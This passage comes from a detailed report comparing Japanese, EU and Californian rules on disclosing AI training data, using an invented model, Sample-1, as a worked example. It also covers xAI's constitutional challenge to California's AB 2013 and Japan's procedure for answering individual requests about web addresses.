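| Synthetic data | "Used, to improve mathematical reasoning" | A description of the unreleased model and, where rights holders need it, its training data | "Yes" |

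The California disclosure is the most informative about the licensed archives, because the state's statute calls for the "sources or owners" of datasets. A less careful company might list its suppliers without saying which data came from whom. The Californian law firm ECJ asks whether such a list would be enough, and says that a single summary of all the datasets is arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose. That seems right, since several of the twelve topics make little sense when applied to a mixture of datasets.

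The "yes" about licences in the EU summary could mislead readers, because the two licensed archives supplied less than 1 percent of the tokens and the company reports only one size for all its text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". The EU answer on synthetic data is the best of the three. A novelist could learn from it that the unreleased model had been trained on books, which she could not learn from the Californian "yes".

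### The EU calculations

For Sample-1, the EU's 3 percent threshold for naming public datasets comes to 120 billion tokens.

| Public dataset | Tokens | Share of the 4 trillion | Must the company name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web archive | 3 trillion | 75% | Yes |
| Source code | 700 billion | 17.5% | Yes |
| Scientific papers | 190 billion | 4.75% | Yes |
| Books | 96 billion | 2.4% | No |
| Encyclopedia | 14 billion | 0.35% | No |

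The company does not have to name the books dataset, which could hold 800,000 novels. If it had crawled the web archive's pages itself, its public datasets would have totalled only 1 trillion tokens. The threshold would then have been 30 billion tokens, and the company would have had to name the books dataset.

For its own crawl, a large company lists 200,000 of the 2 million domains. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) lists only 1,000, or one in every 2,000, because 5 percent would be 100,000 and its list is capped at 1,000. In the EU, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and stays within certain financial limits. A small AI company can train on as many websites as a large one, and the owners of those websites have the same interest in knowing that their sites were used.

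According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus extended several of the AI Act's simplified measures for SMEs to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. But the template still offers the shorter list only to SMEs, so a small mid-cap should assume it has to list all 200,000.

If the company ranks domains by tokens, any site that supplied more than 35 million tokens is certain to be among the 200,000, because 200,000 sites of that size would make up the entire crawl. That is about 35,000 news articles of 1,000 tokens each. To be certain of a place on the SME's list, a site would need more than 7 billion tokens, or 7 million articles. The real cut-offs would be lower because the largest sites supply much more than an equal share, but many regional newspapers on the 200,000-site list would probably be missing from the SME's list.

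The share of text that comes from 1,000 domains depends on how concentrated the data is. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of German academic web pages in which 37 hosts supply half the tokens in the HTML pages (a host is a full network name, and one domain can have several). C4, an older and more general web dataset, is far less concentrated. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), its most common domain accounted for less than 0.05 percent of the dataset, so any 1,000 domains would make up less than half.

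The unit used to rank hosts also matters. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported confusion about the unit two weeks after the template appeared. In *RefinedGAW*, one host supplied 9.3 percent of the HTML tokens from 0.09 percent of the documents. That host ranks first by tokens but could rank much lower by pages.

### Field by field

The last column lists what readers would still not know if the company met only the minimum under all three rules.

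| Field | Japan | European Union | California | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | No set field | One of three bands per type of data | Number of data points, in ranges | Each source's exact share |
| Types of data | Media types, including data for retrieval | Media types, kinds of content, languages | Types of labels, or general characteristics | The individual works |
| Crawled websites | Whether the company crawled | Top 10% of domains; at most 1,000 for an SME | Sources, with no set precision | The pages used |
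| Crawlers | Names, purposes and collection periods, including third parties' crawlers | Names, purposes, behaviour, first and last month | Not required | Which downloaded pages the company kept |
| Public datasets | Outline; the specimen has a name | Names and links above 3%; otherwise a description | Sources or owners | Which items survived filtering |
| Licensed data | That a licence exists | Yes or no; media types | Sources or owners; whether purchased or licensed | The works and the price |
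| Copyright status | Not required | Only in general descriptions of some datasets | Whether any data is protected | Which works are protected |
| Personal information | Not required | Whether user data went into training; sometimes a general description | Yes or no | Whose information |
| Aggregate consumer information | Not required | Not required | Yes or no | Which groups of consumers |
| Synthetic data | Whether used, and why | The model that produced it | Whether used | The amount |
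| Dates | Crawling period | Last acquisition; crawling period | Collection period; first use | When the company copied a given work |
| Cleaning | Not required | Measures against illegal content | Whether and why | The exact filters |
| Opt-outs | Policy on robots.txt and paywalls | Protocols followed | Not required | Whether the crawler obeyed a given site |
| Pirate sites | Efforts to avoid them | Part of the answer on illegal content | Not required | Which sites the company blocked |
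| Output filters and watermarks | Status of each | Not required | Not required | How well they work |
| Model design and training method | Outline | Not required | Not required | Settings and code |

Of the three, only California requires a direct answer on personal information, only the EU requires a list of domains, and only Japan covers what happens after training, through its entries on output filters and watermarks. An illustrator worried about imitations may care more about a filter than about the size of the dataset, but the specimen answer shows only that a filter exists.

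### Can one document satisfy all three?

The company can publish everything the three rules require on a single web page, but the EU summary alone is not enough. The page has to be built around the EU form, because the European Commission requires it, while Japan and California let companies choose their own format.

The EU form also has optional comment fields, which could hold some of the extra information. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, SpeakLeash used one to describe the Polish legal and administrative material and the Silesian and Kashubian Wikipedia pages in its training data. But the researchers took points off the Swiss model family Apertus, which had the best summary overall, for putting irrelevant information in some fields. The company would do better to leave the EU form uncluttered and add two supplements below it.

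The first supplement would cover California's topics, dataset by dataset. Mondaq has published a sample form with a separate block for each dataset or group of datasets, and that format would suit Sample-1. The company would add how each dataset serves the chatbot's purpose, when it first used the data, why it cleaned it, and whether it contains personal or aggregate consumer information. It would also include any data it used only for testing.

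The second supplement would contain the Japanese declaration, the outline of the model's design, and the answers on accountability and the nine intellectual property measures. If the chatbot looks up news articles before answering, the company would describe that collection in this supplement, since the EU form does not require it.

Some answers cannot simply move from one part of the page to another, because similar words have different meanings:

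- **Personal information.** The encyclopedia contains biographies of living people. These are personal data under EU law, but California's definition may exclude them as lawfully public information.
- **Licensed.** A company could call open-source code "licensed" in California, but the EU heading covers only commercial agreements, so the code belongs under public datasets.
- **Public.** Californian readers might take the EU's "public dataset" to mean "public domain", which would be wrong for the novels in the books dataset.
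- **Synthetic data.** California's definition might cover web pages that a model rewrote in order to clean them, but the EU's does not.

The company should therefore answer these points separately and define its terms each time. Otherwise, a reader could find a "yes" and a "no" to what looks like the same question and conclude that one is false.

The update schedules also differ. Suppose the company trains Sample-1 on new conversations in February 2027 and gives it a new ability. California requires fresh documentation before the new version becomes available, the EU may allow up to six months, and Japan's code normally calls for a yearly review. Updating the page with every release would satisfy all three.

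A shared page would also be easier to find. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that the lab had to do a lot of manual searching to find EU summaries, even those that Google, Anthropic and Mistral had put on dedicated pages. The company would still need to link to the shared page from any download page.

The EU summary is public, so American plaintiffs can read its domain list whether or not the list also appears on a shared page. Lawyers may still object that a shared page gives plaintiffs the list.

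However, no page can meet every obligation. The company must also send its form to Japan's Cabinet Office, have a copyright policy for the EU, and answer individual requests under Principles 2 and 3 or explain why it does not.

### What a novelist or photographer could find out

Suppose one of the 800,000 novels in the books dataset is by a writer in Lyon. In the EU summary, she may find only a general description, such as "English and French books, including copyrighted works". The Japanese and Californian answers in the example name the dataset, so she could look for her novel in it if the dataset is still available. For her, the voluntary Japanese code is more useful than the binding EU rule. But this depends on how much the company chooses to disclose, because the code calls only for an outline. A Californian company might also group its smaller datasets together without naming them.

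Finding her novel there would not prove that it survived the company's filtering, but she would have a good reason to ask.

The EU domain list probably would not help her. If she has posted two chapters on her own website, they come to perhaps 10,000 tokens, while the average domain in the crawl supplied 3.5 million. If she posted them on a blogging platform, they would count towards the platform's domain. Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr are among the largest domains in the dataset described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). So are CNN and the *New York Times*, but these companies own everything on their domains or at least know who does.

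A domain list is therefore much more useful to a newspaper publisher with a large website than to most individual creators. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the 10 percent limit, and Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV says that authors are getting "stones instead of bread". The criticism is fair for freelancers with small websites. But even a complete list would not tell a journalist which of her articles the company had used, and a freelancer who writes for a large newspaper will often find its domain on the list already.

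All three disclosures describe Sample-1 as a text-only model, so a photographer can conclude that it was not trained on her pictures, although it may have been trained on her captions.

If the company built an image model from similar sources, a photographer would have the same difficulties as the novelist, plus another because websites often store their pictures on other companies' servers. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that more than 6 percent of the entries in LAION-2B-en, a dataset of links to images with captions, came from cdn.shopify.com. Shopify hosts online shops, so if she had taken product pictures for a small shop, she might find "shopify.com" on the list but neither the shop's name nor her own.

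If the company had licensed her pictures through an agency, the EU summary would contain only a "yes" and a tick for images. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary for Bria 3.2, a real model trained only on licensed data, almost 95 percent for usefulness, but noted that the template requires relatively little disclosure about such data. A summary can therefore score highly even if a photographer cannot learn from it whether her agency was a supplier. California's requirement to disclose "sources or owners" could give her the agency's name, and she could then ask the agency which of her pictures it had licensed.

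## Withholding trade secrets and other sensitive information

A developer that finds an unusually good source of training data has a reason to hide it, because competitors could use it too. Japan's code lets a company withhold such information if it explains why. The European Commission decided in advance which parts of the EU's public summary need less detail. California's AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, and xAI is asking the federal courts to stop the state from enforcing it.

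### Japan: withholding with an explanation

Under the code, companies do not have to disclose trade secrets or information about safety and security. The code does not define trade secrets, but Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act defines them as useful technical or business information that is not publicly known and that its owner manages as a secret. A company applying this definition could probably withhold the exact proportions in which it mixed its training data, but it could not withhold the name of a dataset it has already credited in a research paper. Safety and security information could include the phrases that a filter blocks, because people who knew them could reword their requests to get around the filter.

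Under Principle 1, the company still has to give its reasons for any item it cannot disclose, and the Cabinet Office expects it to write them so that both users and rights holders can fully understand them. A company may also depart from a whole principle, for example because it does not fit how the technology works.

A company that withholds information because of a contract or its terms of service must explain why the provision exists and why the company applies it. A company that has accepted the code must give a further explanation if its terms of service leave a principle with no practical effect. Companies write their own terms and negotiate their own contracts, so without these requirements they could put a confidentiality clause in every data licence and then cite it as their reason for disclosing nothing.

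The government's one sample explanation, for a company that will not name the firm whose model it licenses, barely meets this standard. Apart from a reference to a confidentiality clause, it contains only a remark that the relationship is important to the business, which nearly every company could say about its main supplier.

A company can explain why it is withholding information, and describe that information in general terms, without revealing the secret. For example, a company that will not name the owner of a photo archive it has licensed could explain that the owner also sells to competitors and insisted on confidentiality so that they could not compare prices. It could add that the archive holds two million news photographs taken between 2005 and 2020. A photographer would then know why the name was withheld and could make a reasonable guess about whether her agency was involved.

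The code asks people not to criticise a company immediately "solely" for leaving out some items. Readers can still criticise a poor explanation, or a company that withholds nearly everything. But the request fits poorly with comply or explain, because public criticism is one of the few pressures on companies to write good explanations. The best argument for the request is that without some restraint, a company that openly admits a gap could fare worse than one that hides it behind a vague answer.

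Under Principles 2 and 3, which cover individual requests, companies should consider and discuss a request sincerely before refusing it as a trade secret.

### The EU: less detail in some fields

The AI Act mentions trade secrets in relation to the public summary only in recital 107, not in Article 53(1)(d). But Article 53(1)(b), which covers the information that providers give to companies building on their models, expressly protects trade secrets.

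The Commission balanced transparency against trade secrets when it designed the template, so the form has wide size bands, an unranked list of domains and only a yes-or-no question about licences. The template has no general option to leave a required field blank because the answer is a trade secret. General trade-secret law is unlikely to provide one either, because the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets does not affect rules that require disclosure in the public interest. A developer of a medical model that has found 300 unusually good websites must therefore list those that rank in its top 10 percent, even if the list would help a competitor. In Japan, the same developer could withhold the names and explain why.

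The EU's approach makes the outcome predictable, but it protects information that is not secret. For example, a provider that has publicly announced a licensing deal with a newspaper can still answer the question about licences with just "yes".

Regulators can see more than the public can. Most providers must prepare technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this includes the number of data points, where the data came from and how the provider cleaned and selected it. The AI Office must keep trade secrets in the documentation confidential. Rights holders cannot see the documentation, so it helps them only if the AI Office acts on it.

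### California: a law without a trade-secret exemption

AB 2013 exempts a few kinds of systems, but it doesn't exempt any information, including trade secrets, so a developer whose system is covered must address all twelve topics. The developer can still limit the detail it reveals, because the law requires only a "high-level summary" and allows dataset sizes to be given as ranges.

Unlike AB 2013, California's SB 53, which covers the safety of the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that makes a constitutional challenge less likely to succeed, but acknowledges that they can also reduce transparency.

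xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It posted a short disclosure the next day as a precaution. On 16 January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case, *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, continued. The company has since become SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but the case still carries its old name.

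### The claim that California is taking property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide research, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning and refining them, are trade secrets. It argues that competitors who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. To show that it treats this information as secret, xAI describes confidentiality agreements for all employees, security alerts, and access restrictions. Only staff who need a dataset can access it, and their access expires when they no longer need it.

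xAI makes the claim in two forms. The bolder one is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, which means that a court need not weigh the public benefit at all. An owner's right to exclude others is central to property, the company argues, and excluding others is the whole point of a secret. Once a company has published a secret, nothing is left to own.

The other form is a "regulatory" taking. To decide whether one has occurred, courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI says it began developing models in spring 2023, months before the bill existed, and expected trade-secret law to protect its work. It also argues that the law mainly benefits competitors, because consumers care about how well a model performs and lack the expertise to judge its datasets.

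The bolder claim, that forced disclosure is a per se taking, looks unlikely to succeed. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no successful per se claim over trade secrets. He also notes that these claims usually concern property that the government takes over, whereas a trade secret stops being secret once it is published.

The regulatory takings claim is more conventional and depends largely on timing. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found a possible taking only for data the company had submitted while a federal statute expressly promised confidentiality. California never promised AI developers confidentiality for summaries of their training data, and they had only the general protection of trade-secret law. Any developer that released a model after September 2024, when the governor signed AB 2013, also knew it would have to publish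 a summary. On this reasoning, xAI has a better claim for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which came out before the signing, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025.

California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of selling in its market, and that companies are free to stay out. Hattingh considers this argument much weaker for older systems, because a company that released one in 2023 cannot go back and choose not to.

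### The speech and vagueness claims

The First Amendment protects people and companies from having to say things as well as from censorship, and this includes plain facts they would rather not state. How easily a disclosure law survives depends mostly on which of three tests a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny:** The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass.
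- **Intermediate scrutiny,** from the *Central Hudson* case: The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts use this test for commercial speech.
- **The *Zauderer* test:** The state may require purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service if the duty is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that California is dictating the content of its speech and is trying to influence what models say by exposing data that the state regards as biased. It also calls the exemptions for security, aviation and defence a form of discrimination between viewpoints. That last argument is weak, as Sokhansanj points out, because exempting software that detects intrusions does not obviously favour anybody's opinion.

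The company's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court now hearing its case, blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content. Lawfare traces part of the difficulty for such laws to a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on notices in crisis pregnancy centres. Since then, companies have been able to argue that the lenient *Zauderer* test doesn't apply to disclosures on controversial topics, even factual ones. Reports on hate speech and misinformation are much more clearly controversial than the dates on which a company collected its data.

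Third, xAI claims that AB 2013 is too vague to give fair notice of what it requires. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". It also points out that the law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development", which could include many more datasets if a company considered many but trained on only a few.

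### Why the judge refused the injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He first rejected California's argument that xAI had no standing to sue. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had complied only partly, plainly wanted to disclose no more, and had received no assurance that the state would not enforce the law against it.

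On the taking claim, the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but objected that xAI had not shown that its own were. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes him as faulting a "generalized, abstract pleading" approach. PPC Land reports that xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

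A company must describe a trade secret to prove that it has one. But courts regularly let companies file the details under seal, so xAI could have been more specific without revealing them to its competitors.

On speech, the judge concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between competing products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. His example was someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about datasets. He also noted that the words about "biased" data that xAI had attributed to the state came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill.

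The judge was less sure that the law would ultimately survive. Evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the state could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. He therefore found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but not a likelihood. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long extracts from the order, but its title is slightly too strong, because the judge held only that xAI had not shown it would probably win, not that California probably would.

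The vagueness claim failed for similar reasons. The judge thought the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough for now, and he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He postponed deciding how "training" data differs from "development" data until he had evidence of what lawmakers intended and how the industry uses the terms.

None of this settles whether AB 2013 is constitutional. The judge denied xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its claims, which is the first requirement for an injunction. xAI could still win with better evidence. If the appeals court reversed the decision and granted an injunction, California could still defend the law at trial, although a ruling on which First Amendment test applies would make that defence much easier or harder.

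### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case is No. 26-1591. Its opening brief, from May 2026, calls the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

One of xAI's arguments is strong. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says that the only interest California had offered was "consumer curiosity". The judge agreed that curiosity alone is generally not enough, but he denied the injunction because the state might later prove a stronger interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, however, the state has to justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in 2006 that whoever bears the burden of proof at trial also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. Evidence too thin to decide either way therefore arguably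 counts against California.

California replies that the interest goes beyond curiosity. In its July brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the Attorney General argues that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between AI models. The state also says that xAI has still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

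Several groups filed briefs supporting California on or about 22 July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to a law requiring ingredient labels. The group notes that developers only have to say what kinds of data they used and where the data came from, not hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code. It argues for the lenient *Zauderer* test, which the judge had thought the Supreme Court rarely applies outside misleading advertising. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for relaxed review and finds no undue burden on xAI.

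The comparison with ingredient labels helps California less than it may seem to. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites, another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The court considered the recipes valuable trade secrets and said that a possible public benefit was not enough to justify destroying them. However, the law required tobacco companies to list each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity, which is much closer to a recipe than a high-level summary of datasets.

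The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and a group of AI researchers also warn in a brief that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Benchmark contamination means that a model has seen a test's questions during training, so its score overstates its ability. This answers part of xAI's case. The company says that consumers should rely on performance tests instead of information about data, but such tests are less reliable if nobody knows what the model trained on.

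The Ninth Circuit heard oral argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Almost any fact about a product could interest some buyer, so California needs a limit that would let it demand information about training data but not, say, a company's internal strategy papers. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Judge Bernal has paused his proceedings until it does, but developers still have to publish their summaries.

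Transformer reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling in the appeal could undo other existing and future AI transparency requirements. The court could also rule more narrowly, treating some of AB 2013's twelve topics differently from others. It did something similar in a separate case, where it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

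### What a competitor could use

xAI's own motion gives a reason to separate the topics. On intellectual property, personal information and consumer information, the company argues that California would take its secrets only if the state demanded more than a "yes" or "no". That narrows the dispute considerably.

A disclosure would hurt a company if it gave competitors information they didn't already have and could use. The table applies this test to the main kinds of information about training data.

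| Information | Value to a competitor | Who must disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data includes copyrighted works | None, since this is true of nearly every large model | Developers in California |
| The name of a popular public dataset | Very little, since anyone can download it | EU providers, if the dataset is large; probably developers in California, if it is a main source |
| Total size, in a wide range | Very little | EU providers; developers in California |
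| That the company cleaned its data, and why | Little, unless the purpose is unusual | Developers in California |
| The name of an unusual source or supplier | Possibly high | Probably developers in California, for main sources; EU providers, if it is among their top crawled domains |
| The exact share of each source | High | Nobody |
| Filtering rules and code | High | Nobody |

Companies accepting Japan's code may withhold any of these that is a trade secret, if they explain why.

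Most of what xAI describes as valuable is in the last two rows. AB 2013 does not require a company to publish, for example, how it balances text, images and audio or how it refines its data, though xAI is probably right that competitors would benefit from knowing. Hattingh similarly points out that a company that has invented a better way of selecting data can say that it filters its datasets without revealing the method.

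The court orders that xAI cites do not change this. They come from copyright cases, including one against OpenAI, in which judges restricted access to AI companies' training data. The orders show that judges take the data's secrecy seriously when opposing lawyers want to inspect it, but a public summary describing the data's sources in general terms reveals far less.

xAI has a better case on unusual sources. Its motion gives the example of a legal AI model. Many developers would use the websites of federal and state courts, it says, but some might also use less obvious sources, such as Justia, a free legal website, or the US Government Publishing Office. These are poor examples of secrets, because any competent competitor building a legal model would soon find both. The motion's other example is more convincing: a developer might assemble a collection of briefs on common legal questions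 from non-public sources. A competitor that learned of the collection could build its own, or approach the law firms that supplied the briefs.

In its final appeal brief, from September, xAI argued that competitors could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. This is true if a source is unexpected, but disclosing an obvious one hardly matters. Disclosure also matters less if the company has an exclusive licence, because competitors cannot buy the data even if they know who supplies it.

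Answers that are harmless individually might also be useful to a competitor when combined. US law recognises that a new combination of public facts can be a trade secret, and xAI relies on this. Suppose the developer of Sample-1, the invented model described earlier, published the exact size of every dataset. A competitor could calculate that 58 percent of the tokens came from the company's own crawl, 33 percent from public datasets and about 6 percent from synthetic data, and could copy that mix in its next model. If the company instead gave the crawl as "1 to 10 trillion tokens" and the public datasets as "1 to 5 trillion", the competitor could not tell which was larger. A careful company can avoid most of this risk by using ranges.

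xAI's two main complaints about the information are also hard to combine. It says that the summaries would be almost useless to consumers but extremely valuable to competitors. Both could be true of technical details that only engineers understand, but an ordinary user can understand a supplier's name or a collection date. As Hattingh notes, researchers and journalists can also explain the more technical answers to everyone else.

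California has a similar problem. The more its lawyers stress how little detail the law requires, the harder it is to argue that the summaries help anyone choose a model. For example, a statement that a chatbot was trained on "public internet data" reveals no secrets, but it is little help to a clinic or an illustrator.

OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries by January 2026, and Sokhansanj sees no sign that this caused them difficulty. If California accepts those summaries, he argues, xAI will have to show why similar statements would harm it more than they harmed its competitors. But he also describes the summaries, especially OpenAI's, as high-level and general, and when he wrote, the Attorney General had not issued guidance on how much detail the law requires. If the state later decided that the summaries were too vague, their publication would be little evidence of how much harm full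 compliance would cause.

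## Answering a question about a particular work or web address

An illustrator can rarely tell from a summary of training data whether a company collected the page where she posted her drawings. Under Principle 2 of Japan's code, a rights holder who is in legal proceedings, or preparing for them, can ask whether a particular web address is in a model's training data. Under Principle 3, someone who generates a picture and then finds a similar one online can ask the same about the page where they found it. The code is voluntary, so neither principle gives anyone a legal right to an answer.

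### Who can ask, and for what

| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | A rights holder in or preparing for a lawsuit, mediation or similar proceedings, or that person's lawyer | Someone who generated content with the company's system or service |
| What they supply | The web address, their grounds for asking, and reasons showing that they qualify | The output, the prompt, the address of the similar content, and their grounds for asking |
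| What they promise | To use the answer only for the purpose they state | The same, and not to use it in legal proceedings |
| What the company answers | Whether the address is in the data it used for training or validation | The same |

When it answers, the company only has to use information it can easily access and verify. The question people can ask is also narrower than many rights holders wanted. At the August meeting of AI時代の知的財産権検討会, the secretariat confirmed that people can ask whether a particular web address is in the data, but not whether the data contains something that resembles their work.

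In the Cabinet Office's typical example, a creator gives the address of the page containing her work but asks whether its domain was among those the company crawled or was included in data from a third party. A company that follows this example could answer for "example.com" without addressing any particular page on it.

A business that runs its service on someone else's model may not know the answer. It then names the model's developer, and the rights holder has to make a new request to that developer. The provisional English translation of this point mistakenly uses "requesting party" for the company that receives the request.

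The code sets no deadline, but companies should answer promptly. They may charge fees or cap the number of requests to prevent abuse, as long as this does not make people give up, but the code gives no figures. According to the Cabinet Office minutes of 21 April, some consultation respondents wanted low fees or exemptions for individual creators, while others wanted the government to suggest standard amounts. Suggested amounts would have helped, because a fee that is minor for a publisher could deter a freelancer.

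### One request from start to finish

Suppose an illustrator in Kyoto sees a mug in an online shop with a fox that closely resembles one she posted on her website in 2022. The shop's owner says he made the picture with an AI image generator and had never seen hers. To win a copyright claim against him, she has to show that his fox derives from hers. Under guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, a court would normally infer this if the model was trained on her drawing, even if the owner did not know her work.

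She demands in writing that the shop owner stop selling the mugs, and asks a lawyer about suing him. This should bring her within Principle 2. She could not have used it if she had only wondered whether any model had learned from her drawings. Japan's newspaper publishers wanted "preparing" to include the time when someone is still deciding whether to sue, and one respondent pointed out that people need the information before they prepare a case. The final text does not define "preparing".

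Next, she looks on the AI company's website for its policy on requests and sends:

- a copy of her letter to the shop owner, to show that she is preparing for proceedings
- the address of the page with her fox
- the two pictures side by side, as her grounds for asking
- the purpose of her request, with a promise to use the answer for nothing else.

She should word the purpose carefully. If she mentions only her claim against the shop owner, she cannot use the answer against the AI company later. Adding a possible claim against the AI company would let her do so, but it also gives the company a reason to refuse, because the code lets a company consider its own litigation strategy when it is the opponent.

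The company then looks for her address in its crawling records and in any lists that came with datasets from other suppliers. It might reply that its crawler collected pages from her domain between March 2022 and June 2023, but it cannot tell whether the page with the fox was among them. This reply would be useful evidence because the website contains only her work. It would be almost worthless if she had posted the fox on a platform with thousands of other illustrators.

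A "no" would not settle the matter either, because a fan might have reposted the fox on another website and the company might have collected it there. The illustrator can ask about that address too, if she knows it and the company's cap allows another request. If the company refuses to answer, she can still sue the shop owner and rely on how similar the pictures are.

### Users who find a similar picture

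Suppose the shop owner searches the web before selling any mugs and finds the illustrator's fox himself. Under Principle 3, he could send the AI company his picture, his prompt and the address of her page. If the company replied that her domain was in its data, he would have good reason to choose another picture.

Naohiro Furukawa, the ABEJA lawyer who spoke for 11 AI companies, saw almost no need for this. In his statement to the Cabinet Office, he argued that anyone who notices a resemblance should not use the picture. That advice is sensible if the picture took a minute to make, but less helpful to a company that has built an advertising campaign around a character and then finds a vaguely similar one on an obscure website.

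One respondent could not understand why users must promise to keep the answer out of legal proceedings, even if it reveals that the company trained on pirated material. The promise is probably meant to keep the two principles separate. Without it, the illustrator could avoid the conditions in Principle 2 by generating a fox herself and asking as a user.

But the promise gives users little help if someone sues them. The shop owner could not use the company's answer in his defence, and the copyright scholar Tatsuhiro Ueno understood Principle 2 to be unavailable to people accused of infringement. Furukawa replied that a user could ask a court to declare that he had not infringed and then use the court's procedures to get information, but few people who sell mugs would do this.

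### Which refusals count as explanations

A company that accepts the code can still decline Principles 2 and 3 if it explains why. In comments to the Cabinet Office in January, the Japan Association of New Economy complained that it was unclear what an adequate explanation would contain. The final text and the secretariat's replies in August give some guidance.

| Reason for refusing | Does it count as an explanation? |
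|---|---|
| Answering is technically impossible | Yes, if the company gives its grounds |
| The answer would reveal a trade secret or sensitive security information | Yes, but the company should first consider and discuss the request sincerely |
| The company has no system for answering | No, it should also explain when it expects to have one |
| Answering is expensive | Hardly, according to the secretariat |

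A panel member asked how far a small business could plead lack of money. The secretariat replied that companies have to meet many social norms, and that cost alone would be difficult to accept as an excuse. It left open the possibility of an exception when the necessary technology is so expensive that only a few companies can get it.

Yosuke Okada, ABEJA's founder, asked whether "technically impossible" included cases where answering would make a company lose its technical lead over competitors. The secretariat said this was closer to a trade-secret reason, which a company should give separately.

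These rules favour companies that keep poor records, because a company that deleted its records can truthfully say it is unable to answer, while one with good records is supposed to answer even if it has little money. The training logs in Principle 1 reduce this problem only if companies keep them long enough.

### How the first companies responded

The companies that filed on the first day differed on whether to answer individual requests. 春夏冬 reports that Google and ABEJA declined both principles, while SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, agreed to answer.

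Google wrote that disclosure for individual web addresses does not reflect current technical reality. It gave three reasons:

- A model is not a database of its training data, and the original data and web addresses are not stored in it.
- Google currently has no mechanism for reliably telling outsiders whether a particular address was used in training.
- Publishing such information could reveal trade secrets or sensitive safety information.

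ABEJA said it does not have the web addresses from which its training datasets were crawled. It has published some of the datasets and told people to search those themselves.

SB Intuitions will tell rights holders and users whether an address is in its training or validation data, or among the sources of that data, "within the range it judges reasonable". That range depends on the records it has kept. The company has published a policy on the scope and timing of its answers, and it takes requests through a form on its website. It has wide discretion to refuse, but the illustrator would know where to send her request and roughly when to expect a reply.

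### Does it matter that models do not store web addresses?

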